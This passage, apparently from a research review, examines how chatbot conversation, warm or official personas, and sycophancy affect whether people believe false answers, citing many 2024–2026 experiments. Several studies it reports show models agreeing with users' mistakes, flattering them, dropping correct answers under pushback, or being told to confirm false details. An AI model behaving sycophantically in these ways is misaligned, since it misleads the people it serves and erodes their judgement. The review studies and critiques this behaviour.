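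The chatbot may have done worse partly because many people barely used it. About 31% of those assigned to it sent fewer than three messages. Most had to leave the survey for a separate chat page, which gave them an extra chance to lose interest. If the chatbot had no effect on that 31%, its effect on everyone else would be about 0.42 points, closer to the article's effect.

Participants also rated their confidence that votes across the country would be counted accurately. The estimated increase was 0.20 points for the chatbot and 0.02 for the article, but this difference was not significant either. Still, it fits a suggestion by Linegar and colleagues that facts alone may be enough to refute a specific rumour, while conversation may matter more for broad attitudes.

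### What people take away from a conversation

Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, controlled the facts more tightly. They chose five arguments for recycling and five for public transport, each with a supporting fact (for example, recycling a ton of paper saves about 17 trees). Participants read an essay, talked to a chatbot or played a text-based game about one of the two topics. The researchers used software to check that every format covered all five facts.

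People rated the chatbot experience highest, and it made the topic seem more important to them. But their impressions didn't reliably reflect how much they learned. People who played the game thought they had learned less than the essay readers did, yet they scored higher on a quiz the next day. The length of a conversation was more closely related to how people felt about it than to what they learned.

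So conversation can change attitudes even when the list of facts is the same. But the quiz tested whether people remembered the facts, and someone can remember the figure of 17 trees without believing it.

People may also think more about a fact when it comes up in conversation than when they read it in an essay. In one example conversation, the chatbot mentioned that the average commuter saves over $10,000 a year by using public transport. The person replied that they would buy a new laptop and a new phone, and the chatbot praised the idea. An essay reader might have passed over the same number in a second. The exchange prompts this kind of elaboration, which could help people remember a false number just as well as a true one.

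Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested whether the benefits of a conversation last. Their trial included about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore and used real photographs with false captions. One photograph showed Singapore's president with the president of Ukraine, but the caption described a visit by New Zealand's prime minister. Participants received links, a written explanation, a chatbot conversation or no correction. The chatbot asked about the image, the source and the evidence in turn, and gave its verdict only at the end.

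Of the three kinds of correction in the trial, the chatbot produced the largest immediate gain in discernment, but only about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.097, p = .023). With three corrections tested, a p-value of .023 is modest evidence, and the largest of three small gains doesn't show that the chatbot was better than the written explanation. All three corrections reduced people's willingness to share false claims by about 0.12 standard deviations. Low use can't explain the chatbot's small effect, because at least 98% of the people assigned to it in each country exchanged messages with it.

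A week later, participants judged claims without any help, and the chatbot's advantage had disappeared. The chatbot group had declined relative to the group without corrections, most sharply in India and Singapore. The decline was largest for the chatbot, smaller for the written explanation and smallest for links. Jaidka and colleagues argue that people learn from an engaging conversation to trust the verdict, but not how to reach one themselves.

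Ordinary forgetting could explain part of this pattern, since the group that gained the most could also lose the most. Forgetting is a weaker explanation for India, where the decline was about as large for claims the chatbot had never discussed.

### Why conversation sometimes persuades more

Hackenburg and colleagues, however, reported in *Science* in 2025 that talking with an AI about political issues was clearly more persuasive than a static message. That finding and the conspiracy experiments could reflect the same modest benefit, measured with different precision. If a single message keeps 79% of a dialogue's effect, the dialogue is about 27% more persuasive than the message, and the interval allows for an advantage of up to about 70%.

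The extra persuasion could also come from extra information. Costello and colleagues note that the most effective strategy in Hackenburg's research was having the AI use many facts and pieces of evidence. A conversation has room for more of these than a short message. If the static message is shorter, some of the conversation's advantage comes from its content.

The type of static message used for comparison also matters. If a chatbot is more persuasive than a message that is the same for everyone, the difference could come from tailoring or from the back-and-forth. There is less for the chatbot to add when the message already answers the reader's own reasons, as it did in the conspiracy experiments.

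The subject may matter too. People can oppose a tax for many different reasons, and a fixed message won't anticipate them all. A rumour about dead voters is narrower, so a few facts about how officials update the rolls will answer most people's questions. That would help explain why a plain article worked about as well as conversation against election rumours, while conversation did better on political issues.

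### Do these findings apply to errors?

The trials of true corrections are only indirect evidence about errors. They suggest that people respond to specific, relevant evidence, which could include invented evidence that they can't check. But invented evidence is content, so it should also persuade people on a static page. If the 79% figure applied to errors, a single tailored message full of invented evidence would cause most of the false belief that a conversation could.

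The figure may not carry over, because participants in the conspiracy experiments started out about 80% confident in their theory and had reasons ready to defend it. Someone who asks a chatbot about blood pressure tablets may have no firm opinion and no objections to raise. The first answer may then settle what they believe, as it seems to have done in the car experiment, leaving even less for further dialogue to add.

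When people do push back, the effect depends on how the chatbot responds. Suppose 100 patients read the false claim about blood pressure drugs on a static page, and 40 believe it while 60 doubt it. In a chat that opens with the same claim, 30 of the doubters explain their doubts and 10 of the believers ask a follow-up question. If the chatbot defends the claim with more false reasons and wins over a third of the doubters who spoke up, 50 patients end up believing it. If it admits its mistake to everyone who replied, and they accept the correction, 30 do. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how dialogue can make the same error more or less harmful.

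In the robbery experiment, the researchers instructed the chatbot to confirm false details and to describe conflicting answers as inconsistent with the evidence, so it could only make things worse. The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when it defends its errors, but not how often ordinary chatbots do so. The debunking chatbots, by contrast, were mostly arguing for the truth, so a sceptical question gave them a chance to present more good evidence.

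The debunking AI was instructed to argue against participants' theories even when they were plausible or mostly true. Costello and colleagues had another AI model assess the theories, and it placed 7.5% of them in that category in the first experiment and 10.4% in the second. The average results therefore don't reflect only true corrections, although there were too few of these theories to account for the results.

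Jaidka and colleagues summarise a study of 894 people in the United States and India in which some participants got political information from a chatbot and others got the same content as a static list. The chatbot group felt more confident and thought they had learned more, but they were worse at discerning misinformation. These results suggest that a conversation can make people surer of their knowledge without making them better at spotting what is false, though lower discernment doesn't by itself show that conversation made them gullible.

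## Does a human-like persona make people rely on wrong answers?

A warm manner may make people somewhat more likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answers. The best evidence for this is one borderline result, and two other experiments found no effect of persona on people's decisions. The role a chatbot claims can matter far more, at least when the role comes with new claims about what colleagues or officials do. Personas often change how people rate a chatbot, but a change in ratings doesn't reliably change what people do.

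### The parts of a persona

A persona combines several cues that designers can set separately. A chatbot can write "I think" or stay impersonal. It can be warm or cool, and careful or outgoing. It can claim to be a colleague or an official, and appear as text, a voice or a robot. The source label is another separate cue, because text labelled "AI" can still sound like a friend.

Few experiments isolate the effect of first-person speech. Kim and colleagues came closest when they compared hedges on medical answers and found that "I'm not sure" led to no more overreliance than "It's not clear". The result might be different for confident answers in the first person.

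### The same wrong answers, warm or neutral

*The Decision to Verify* tests warmth most directly. Each of its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions and saw a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the chatbot's answers, chosen at random, were right, and the other three were wrong but plausible near misses. For example, the chatbot named French Guiana as the country with the most forest per person, but French Guiana is a territory of France.

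The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a neutral or a warm chatbot. To keep the content the same, they had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could question the chatbot or search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

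The table shows how the warm chatbot changed the odds of each behaviour. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one. The figures are calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors.

| Behaviour | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong answer | 2.1 (1.1 to 3.9) | .030 |
| Accepting a right answer | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.8) | .057 |
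| Accepting any answer | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.7) | .077 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.3) | .347 |
| Sending the chatbot a message | 0.5 (0.1 to 2.5) | .388 |
| Opening another AI source | 1.3 (0.3 to 5.7) | .751 |
| Opening an ordinary web page | 0.6 (0.1 to 3.1) | .502 |

Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting one from the warm chatbot. The interval runs from 52% to 80%, so the effect could be anywhere from trivial to large.

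The researchers stress that warmth increased agreement when the chatbot was wrong, because only that result was statistically significant. But the estimated effect for right answers was almost as large, so there is no sign that warmth affected wrong answers in particular. If the effect is real, it resembles the one in the earlier worked example, where Chat A's readers believed everything a little more. Combining right and wrong answers should have made such a general effect easier to detect, but the combined result was not significant.

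People could accept more wrong answers without clearly getting fewer questions right because each question had four options. In an invented example, 100 people see a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot. Of these, 50 accept it, 25 choose the right answer and 25 choose another wrong option. If the warm chatbot persuades 17 people in the last group to accept its wrong answer instead, 67 people accept the error, but 25 still answer correctly. The real estimate does not rule out some loss of accuracy.

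The statistical model adjusts for how hard people thought each question was for the chatbot, how confident they were and how many pages they opened. All of these came after people had seen the warm or neutral answer. If warmth works partly by making a chatbot seem more capable, the adjustment removes that part of the effect.

Warmth had no detectable effect on checking. The intervals are too wide to rule out a large effect because participants' habits varied so much, with 82 opening ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Only seven participants mentioned the friendly tone afterwards, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

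### Warmth in an argument against experts

In a later experiment by the same team, warmth did not make people more likely to follow a chatbot's advice. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants first decided whether to approve this budget. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again.

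Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, which the researchers had written in advance. Some participants got a warm version that used emojis and praised their questions. Others got explanations tailored to their job, studies or hobbies, some got both, and some got neither.

In each group, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Neither warmth (standardised effect −0.04, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.12, p = .607) nor tailoring (−0.01, p = .900) had a detectable effect on decisions, and neither did combining the two (p = .438).

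Warmth made the assistant less persuasive, contrary to what one might expect. On a scale from 0 to 100, the warm assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the neutral one did (p = .031). Tailoring alone had a similar effect, while the version with both cues was about as persuasive as the version with neither. Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. The separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, which had changed along with the cues.

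The experiment also tested whether these cues work through trust, and found no sign that they do. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed people's emotional trust in the assistant or their trust in its competence. The estimated effect on decisions through trust was −0.01 for warmth and −0.03 for tailoring, and both intervals included zero.

These decisions don't measure overreliance, because the budget question had no right answer. Someone who changed their mind may have found the objections convincing. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, but the assistant spoke last, and the experts couldn't reply.

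### A friendly or a scientific adviser

Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, also found no effect of persona on reliance, but their experiment had only 57 participants. Participants clicked through a prepared conversation about coffee and heart health. The friendly version used humour and emojis, and warned that unfiltered coffee could "mess up your cholesterol levels". The scientific version called filtered coffee "less atherogenic". Both versions made the same claims, including an error in one of the three replies. Links under each reply led to correct information.

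Participants then answered three true-or-false questions and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Persona had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the chatbot, how often they were right, or how much they trusted it. However, each person saw only one error, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect on belief in errors.

Degachi and colleagues report that people loaded the source pages more often with the friendly persona (p = .007), but this is weak evidence that friendliness encourages checking. Two-thirds of participants clicked no link at all, while four loaded pages more than 20 times each. The coefficient for persona was −71 on a logarithmic scale, which taken literally would reduce page loads to almost zero. This suggests that the model included too many interactions for so few people. The model was also designed for counts whose variance is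 about equal to their average, but here the variance was 16 times the average before any adjustment.

Persona showed no overall effect on how many different links people clicked. But people with low health literacy, unlike the others, clicked more links with the scientific persona. They may have needed the sources to understand its answers, since some participants found its language difficult.

### Speaking as a colleague or as the health department

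A chatbot's claimed role had a much larger effect in a study of community health workers in rural India. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 female workers static mock-ups of WhatsApp chats. Each woman judged four pieces of advice and said whether she would follow them. Some of the advice was wrong. Two of the four situations had clear answers in the workers' official training, such as when to give a vaccine. In the other two, official guidance conflicted with local realities, such as a family's resistance to a hospital birth.

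The mock-ups used four personas. The neutral one had a plain robot as its picture and gave only the advice. Another quoted statistics about what other health workers in the area did. A friendlier one told stories about individual colleagues, and a formal one spoke for the health department.

Across all four personas, the women accepted 58.7% of the wrong advice in the clear situations. The rate varied widely between personas, as the table shows. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

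| Persona | Wrong advice accepted, clear situations | Wrong advice accepted, contested situations | Correct advice accepted, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 of 18 | 8 of 15 | 21 of 25 |
| Colleagues' statistics | 8 of 14 | 12 of 15 | 23 of 29 |
| Colleague's story | 18 of 20 | 16 of 16 | 24 of 28 |
| Health department | 1 of 11 | 1 of 14 | 35 of 39 |

The women accepted 34 of 36 wrong answers from the storytelling persona and 2 of 25 from the formal health department persona. They accepted correct advice at similar rates from all four personas, so the formal persona greatly improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them more cautious.

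But these personas also changed what the chatbot claimed. In the hospital birth example, the neutral chatbot wrongly advised health workers to stop persuading the family if they disagreed. The statistical version added that 81% of health workers in the area did this, and the storytelling version said that a colleague had done it. Both statements are evidence for the advice, since a health worker who is unsure of the rule could reasonably give weight to what experienced colleagues do. One participant gave this reason for accepting the advice. The friendly persona therefore added false support for the error, as the police chatbot did in the robbery experiment.

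The formal persona's errors were also easier to catch because it presented its bad advice as official policy. These women had 15 years of experience on average and had trained on that policy, so they could compare the claim with what they remembered. One said she already knew the answer, and the official style made her slow down and notice the mistake.

Patients don't have that training, so if a chatbot told them that, under health department guidelines, most people with high blood pressure need no drugs, the official voice might make the error more convincing. The evidence that a formal persona prompts checking also comes only from what the women said in interviews, because the researchers did not log searches or other checks.

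The groups were small, and the questions each woman saw were randomly chosen from five in each category, so some personas may have been paired with errors that were easier to spot. That could explain part of the gap between 94% and 8%, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Labels that add no new claims have had smaller effects. In Greussing and colleagues' study, readers found the same information slightly less credible from a chatbot than from a scientist. In Anderl's experiment, removing ChatGPT's name and logo made no detectable difference. However, Wadhwa and colleagues cite a study by Kollerup and colleagues in which different descriptions of an AI dermatologist's ability and integrity changed how much people said they trusted it, even though the underlying information was the same.

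### What makes a chatbot seem trustworthy

People's ratings suggest that a chatbot gains more trust by seeming competent than by seeming human. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people talk to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, US history, healthy living or relationships. They varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for about half of the participants, and its cognitive empathy (working out what someone else feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) for the rest.

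The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale rose between the lowest and highest level of each quality.

| Quality | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | Not significant | 2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | Not significant |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, without making the chatbot seem significantly more human. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human without raising trust. These results don't fit well with the theory that people trust chatbots because they treat them as people. It may also be sensible to trust the competent chatbot more, because instructing a chatbot to be less competent could make its answers worse.

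Almost all of warmth's effect on trust came between the low and medium levels, and medium and high did not differ significantly (p = .918). This could help explain the weak results in the experiments on decisions, because their neutral chatbots already scored above the midpoint for warmth, at 4.78 out of 7 in *The Decision to Verify* and 4.49 in the budget experiment. Extra emojis may do little to make a chatbot more persuasive if people already find it friendly, but a cold chatbot might be noticeably less persuasive.

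"Friendly" can also mean different things. In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) showed 190 people screenshots of answers about a trip to Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film. GPT-4 had rewritten the answers to show a high or low level of one personality trait. The participants rated the answers' credibility from 1 to 7.

| Trait | Low level | High level | p |
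|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 3.85 | 5.57 | < .001 |
| Agreeableness | 3.81 | 4.83 | < .001 |
| Extraversion | 5.34 | 4.71 | .031 |
| Neuroticism | 5.20 | 4.58 | .015 |
| Openness | 5.06 | 4.87 | .372 |

People found a chatbot more credible when it was agreeable and less credible when it was extraverted, although many would call both traits friendly. A warm persona that combines kindness with exclamation marks and emojis may therefore have opposing effects on credibility.

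The largest difference, for conscientiousness, is mostly due to content. The researchers told GPT-4 to keep the facts, but the conscientious answers contained more information and averaged 208 words, compared with 141 for the careless ones. One recipe gave exact quantities and times, while the other had readers boil the spaghetti until "it's not crunchy". Readers would have reason to trust the first recipe more regardless of persona. The screenshots also contained no planted errors, so the ratings don't show whether a conscientious persona would make a false answer more believable.

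### Does a voice or a body add trust?

In *Trust by Interface*, a small test by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), a more human-like form didn't increase trust. Sixteen people looked up health information using a text chat, a smart speaker and a simple robot, all connected to GPT-4. They trusted the information from the text chat more than the information from the robot (p = .024). The smart speaker did not differ significantly from either.

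The robot couldn't move its body, so a more lifelike one might have done better. The experiment also had too few participants to show that people trust text and speech equally. The participants' explanations are more informative than the ratings. They said text was familiar and easier to take in, and that they could look back at it and compare different parts.

That last advantage may explain why errors were harder to catch with the voice assistant in Anderl's experiments. People could miss more errors when listening to a voice without trusting it more.

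### Why ratings and behaviour differ

People who trust chatbots more tend to rely on them more. In *The Decision to Verify*, people with higher trust were more likely to accept wrong answers (p < .001) and much less likely to open an ordinary web page (p < .001). They were more likely to ask the chatbot further questions, which meant using the source of the error to check its own answer. One participant admitted trusting ChatGPT rather blindly after using it throughout the day.

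A design that raises trust won't necessarily raise reliance. Differences between people reflect years of experience, knowledge and habit, which an emoji doesn't change, as well as their view of the chatbot. The researchers also measured trust after the task, so some people may have reported high trust because they had just accepted most of the answers.

Several of these experiments show ratings and behaviour moving separately:

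- In the budget experiment, people who said they knew more about AI had less trust in the assistant's competence but were more likely to follow it.
- Warmth and tailoring changed how confident people were in the experts without detectably changing their decisions. A shift of a few points may be too small to tip a yes-or-no choice.
- The Indian health workers chose the health department chatbot in only 11 of its 61 comparisons with other personas, yet it was the one that led them to the best decisions. They chose the storytelling chatbot in 53 of 61.

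The last result should worry designers who rely on user preferences to choose a persona, because the one people liked most was also the one whose errors they almost always accepted. *The Decision to Verify* cites a similar finding by Takayanagi and colleagues, whose participants trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

Some people also say they trust a chatbot because they could check its answers, even if they don't. One participant in Degachi and colleagues' experiment was satisfied because the chatbot had supplied links, although the participant had not opened any of them.

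### Does a relationship matter more than a single cue?

Most of these experiments showed people a persona for a few minutes. Someone who has confided in the same chatbot for months might react differently to its mistakes, since people often trust a friend more than a stranger. No experiment described here followed such a relationship, but Sen and Lee (2026) tried to create a brief version of one in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*.

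One study recruited 120 people to talk to Drew, a chatbot that made small talk, asked about their favourite dishes and mentioned its own. Drew then made a false claim about food or sleep, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from a web page, Drew itself or another chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by similar amounts, between 2.6 and 3.0 points on a seven-point scale (p = .638). But the source of the correction again affected how much people trusted Drew. People who heard the correction from Drew rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.79 after Dr. Kerry's correction and 4.76 after the web page's. Ratings of Drew's expertise followed the same pattern.

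Some participants saw Drew's correction as a sign of honesty. Others, who had learned of the error elsewhere, came to see the earlier friendliness as a trick. Friendliness can therefore make an error more damaging once people discover it, but many errors in everyday use go unnoticed.

Sen and Lee also argue that a social connection with a chatbot makes corrections more effective when they come from the chatbot itself. In the group that Drew corrected, people who said they had shared more about themselves changed their beliefs more (r = 0.38). There was almost no such correlation in the other two groups. But people described their connection with Drew after the correction, so those whom Drew had just persuaded may have remembered the conversation more fondly. That would produce the correlation only in the group Drew corrected. The published statistics also cover only 102 people, about a third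 of whom were in that group.

The experiment can't show whether friendliness made the false claims more believable in the first place, because every group had the small talk. Testing that would have required some participants to hear the same claim about spinach from a chatbot that skipped the small talk. The conversation also lasted only about 15 minutes, and Sen and Lee note that relationships with chatbots develop in stages over a much longer time.

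The evidence about regular users is also inconclusive. In both *The Decision to Verify* (r = 0.33) and the budget experiment, people who used chatbots more frequently trusted them more, possibly because experience builds trust or because people who already trust chatbots use them more. In Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's experiment, however, frequent users believed the false claims about as much as everyone else. Regular use also does not imply a relationship with one persona, since someone can ask a chatbot for recipes every day without feeling attached to it.

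## Does sycophancy make false answers more trusted, or make more answers false?

Sycophancy makes more answers false and leads chatbots to leave out information that would show users their own mistakes. Only weak evidence suggests that praise makes people more likely to believe a particular false answer. People tend to trust a chatbot more when it takes their side than when it criticises them. This could make its later errors more convincing, but experiments haven't yet tested that.

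### Four replies to the same mistake

Suppose a user plans to take double the maximum dose of a painkiller because they are unusually tall, and asks a chatbot whether that is right. It isn't. The chatbot could reply in four ways.

| | No praise | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | "Yes, you can double the dose at your height." | "Great question! Yes, you can double the dose at your height." |
| Corrects | "No, the maximum is the same at your height." | "Great question! No, the maximum is the same at your height." |

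The rows differ in their claims because agreeing adds a false statement about the dose, which could also mislead people in print. Within each row, the two columns contain the same claims, so any difference between them comes from how people react to praise.

Suppose 70 users in 100 take the double dose after plain agreement, 75 after agreement with praise, and 10 after a plain correction. The gap between a flattering, agreeable chatbot and a blunt, accurate one would be 65 users, and praise would account for only five of them. A company that compared only those two chatbots might blame the flattery for the gap.

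Some praise is also part of an answer's content. A chatbot that says "You clearly know a lot about medicine" vouches for the user's judgement, which gives them a reason to believe the dose they suggested, while "Great question!" gives them no such reason.

When a sycophantic chatbot agrees with a user's mistake, the user already finds the error plausible, whereas a random mistake in an encyclopedia might contradict something the reader knows. People may therefore accept more of the chatbot's errors than the encyclopedia's, even if they trust the chatbot no more than the encyclopedia.

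Readers seem to distinguish agreement from praise. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people rate chatbots after reading their conversations with other users. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. Readers tended to view chatbots favourably when they rated them as excited and unfavourably when they rated them as obsequious, but the pattern for agreement was mixed. People may be more forgiving of flattery when they receive it themselves.

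*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) describes an experiment with almost the same design as the table. The chatbot either adapted to the user's position or stayed balanced, and either paid compliments or kept a neutral tone. But adopting someone's position on an issue differs from confirming a factual mistake, so the experiment doesn't test belief in errors.

### True examples that support a wrong idea

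An agreeable chatbot can mislead people even when all its statements are true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sequences, and they guessed and rated again after each one. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two.

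The researchers told one version of the chatbot to choose sequences that fitted the person's guess, such as 8-10-12. Another chose sequences that broke it, such as 2-8-14, and a third showed random even numbers. All of these sequences were supposed to fit the true rule. A default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| Chatbot's sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
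|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default model | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People's confidence rose much more with sequences that fitted their guess than with sequences that broke it (p < .001), including among those who never found the rule. The effect on finding the rule is less certain, because the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% was not significant (p = .143). The default model's results were close to those of the confirming version, and people did far better with random sequences than with the default model.

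People can reason correctly and still end up with this kind of misplaced confidence. Suppose the numbers run from 2 to 20. There are 1,000 possible sequences of three even numbers, counting repeats, but only eight of them go up by two. Suppose also that someone thinks the two rules are equally likely. Their only mistake is to assume that the chatbot picks at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, when its choice actually depends on their guess. If they then see 8-10-12, which is 125 times as likely under the narrower rule, they should become 99% sure of the wrong answer.

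Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that when a chatbot draws its examples from whichever rule a person guesses, the examples bring people no closer to the truth on average. If people guess each rule as often as their evidence warrants, average belief in each rule stays the same, but each person becomes more confident in their own guess as the examples accumulate.

This is an effect of content, because the groups saw different sequences. A printed list of the same numbers might have misled people just as much, though a printed list can't be adapted to each person's guess. The default model could also have produced sequences like 8-10-12 simply because they resemble 2-4-6, rather than out of sycophancy.

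### Training a model to be warm

Making a chatbot friendlier can also make its answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on replies from real conversations. GPT-4o had first rewritten the replies to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the facts the same.

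On questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models, whose error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap grew to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London as the capital of France, and to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

So roughly two-thirds of the 11-point gap was there even when users hadn't suggested an answer. Warmth training seems to have made the models less accurate in general, and more so when users suggested a wrong answer.

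Retraining alone doesn't seem to explain the extra errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, the models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, sometimes reduced accuracy too, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

These tests had no human participants, so they show only that warmth changed the answers. The persona experiments described earlier ruled out such changes by holding the claims constant.

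Instructions to please the user can do much more damage when the user pushes back. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions, two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the "objective" version was told to put accuracy first and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it.

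On ordinary knowledge questions, all four versions were right 53 to 54% of the time. The researchers then gave them questions about common misconceptions, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. The strongly sycophantic version was about as accurate as the others on ordinary questions, but it usually gave up the right answer under pressure.

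### Taking the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice, where the answer is a judgement of the user's behaviour. They first tested 11 language models on posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models approved of the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

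They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an approving or a critical chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were after approval than after criticism, on seven-point scales.

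| Rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the first experiment and the live chat, trust was 6 to 9% higher after approving replies than after critical ones, and willingness to return was about 13% higher. But the approving and critical replies also gave people opposite information about whether they had behaved well. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, much as the confirming chatbot in the number game left out sequences that would have challenged a guess.

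The first two experiments also changed how the reply came across while keeping the verdict the same. In the first, half of the replies were neutral and half were warm and human-like, which is close to praise but not quite the same. Style had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, and it didn't significantly change the effect of approval on either.

In the second, everyone read the same text, but half believed a person had written it. That belief raised trust in the adviser's integrity by 1.09 points, more than approval did, but had no significant effect on how right people felt. If people felt right mainly because they trusted the adviser, such a large gain in trust should have made them feel more right.

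One result from the second experiment points the other way. Approval had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. But the researchers measured this impression instead of assigning it, so people who already liked the verdict may have been more likely to call the adviser objective.

### Does flattery raise trust, or does criticism lower it?

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral reply for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore can't show whether approval raised trust or criticism lowered it. Naveed and Fain included a default chatbot, which helps to answer this.

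In the experiment, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four chatbots. On a five-point scale, they trusted the objective version 0.52 points less than the default (95% interval 0.25 to 0.78), with average ratings of 3.73 and 4.26. Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the default, so extra flattery did not detectably increase trust. The default already tended to agree with users, though. In separate tests, it sided with their stated views 72 to 80% of the time, where 50% would have been neutral.

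People may have trusted the objective version less because it sounded brusque, as well as because it disagreed with them. They rated it 0.78 points less respectful than the default. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed agreement and tone together.

The difference in trust also had no clear effect on opinions. People changed their ratings of a policy in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the four chatbots (p = .671). They lost confidence more often with the objective version (13.9% of discussions) than with the default (3.6%), although the overall test across the four versions was borderline (p = .056). In a second experiment, 198 people got help writing emails, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ significantly either.

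Sycophancy can also reduce trust. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) let people use a language model and then choose whether to keep using it. Those given a sycophantic version reported less trust than those given the standard one, and also showed less trust in their choices. This may be because participants could check the model's answers and catch it agreeing with a factual mistake. People can't check an answer this way when the question is who was right in a family quarrel.

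### Why political knowledge didn't suffer

Luettgau and colleagues, who found no difference between chatbots and search engines, also tested sycophancy in follow-up trials with 1,711 people. Participants researched political topics with either ordinary GPT-4o or a version instructed to be either sycophantic or persuasive. The sycophantic version received ten statements summarising the user's views, along with instructions to tell users what they wanted to hear and treat them as experts.

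The special instructions had no detectable effect on how well people told true statements from false ones. The estimated effect was an improvement of 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.12. The instructions could therefore still have reduced discernment by up to 0.06, about a quarter of the 0.26 improvement from research in the main trial.

The sycophantic chatbot also had few obvious mistakes to endorse. It had information about people's opinions, such as whether they thought immigration was good for Britain, but the test covered facts, such as how many migrants had arrived in 2023. A chatbot can agree with someone's opinion without confirming a false statement about numbers.

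The test could also have missed a real change in beliefs. One true statement was that housing asylum seekers costs more than £8 million a day, and one false statement was that most migrants struggle to speak English. Someone who wants less immigration may welcome both. If a sycophantic chatbot made that person believe each statement half a point more, their discernment wouldn't change. The chatbot might also make someone with the opposite view believe both statements less, so even the average ratings could stay the same.

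The trial's measure of extremism could also miss the effect of an agreeable chatbot. It counted people whose political opinions crossed the midpoint of the scale, but such a chatbot would tend to push people further in the direction they already leaned.

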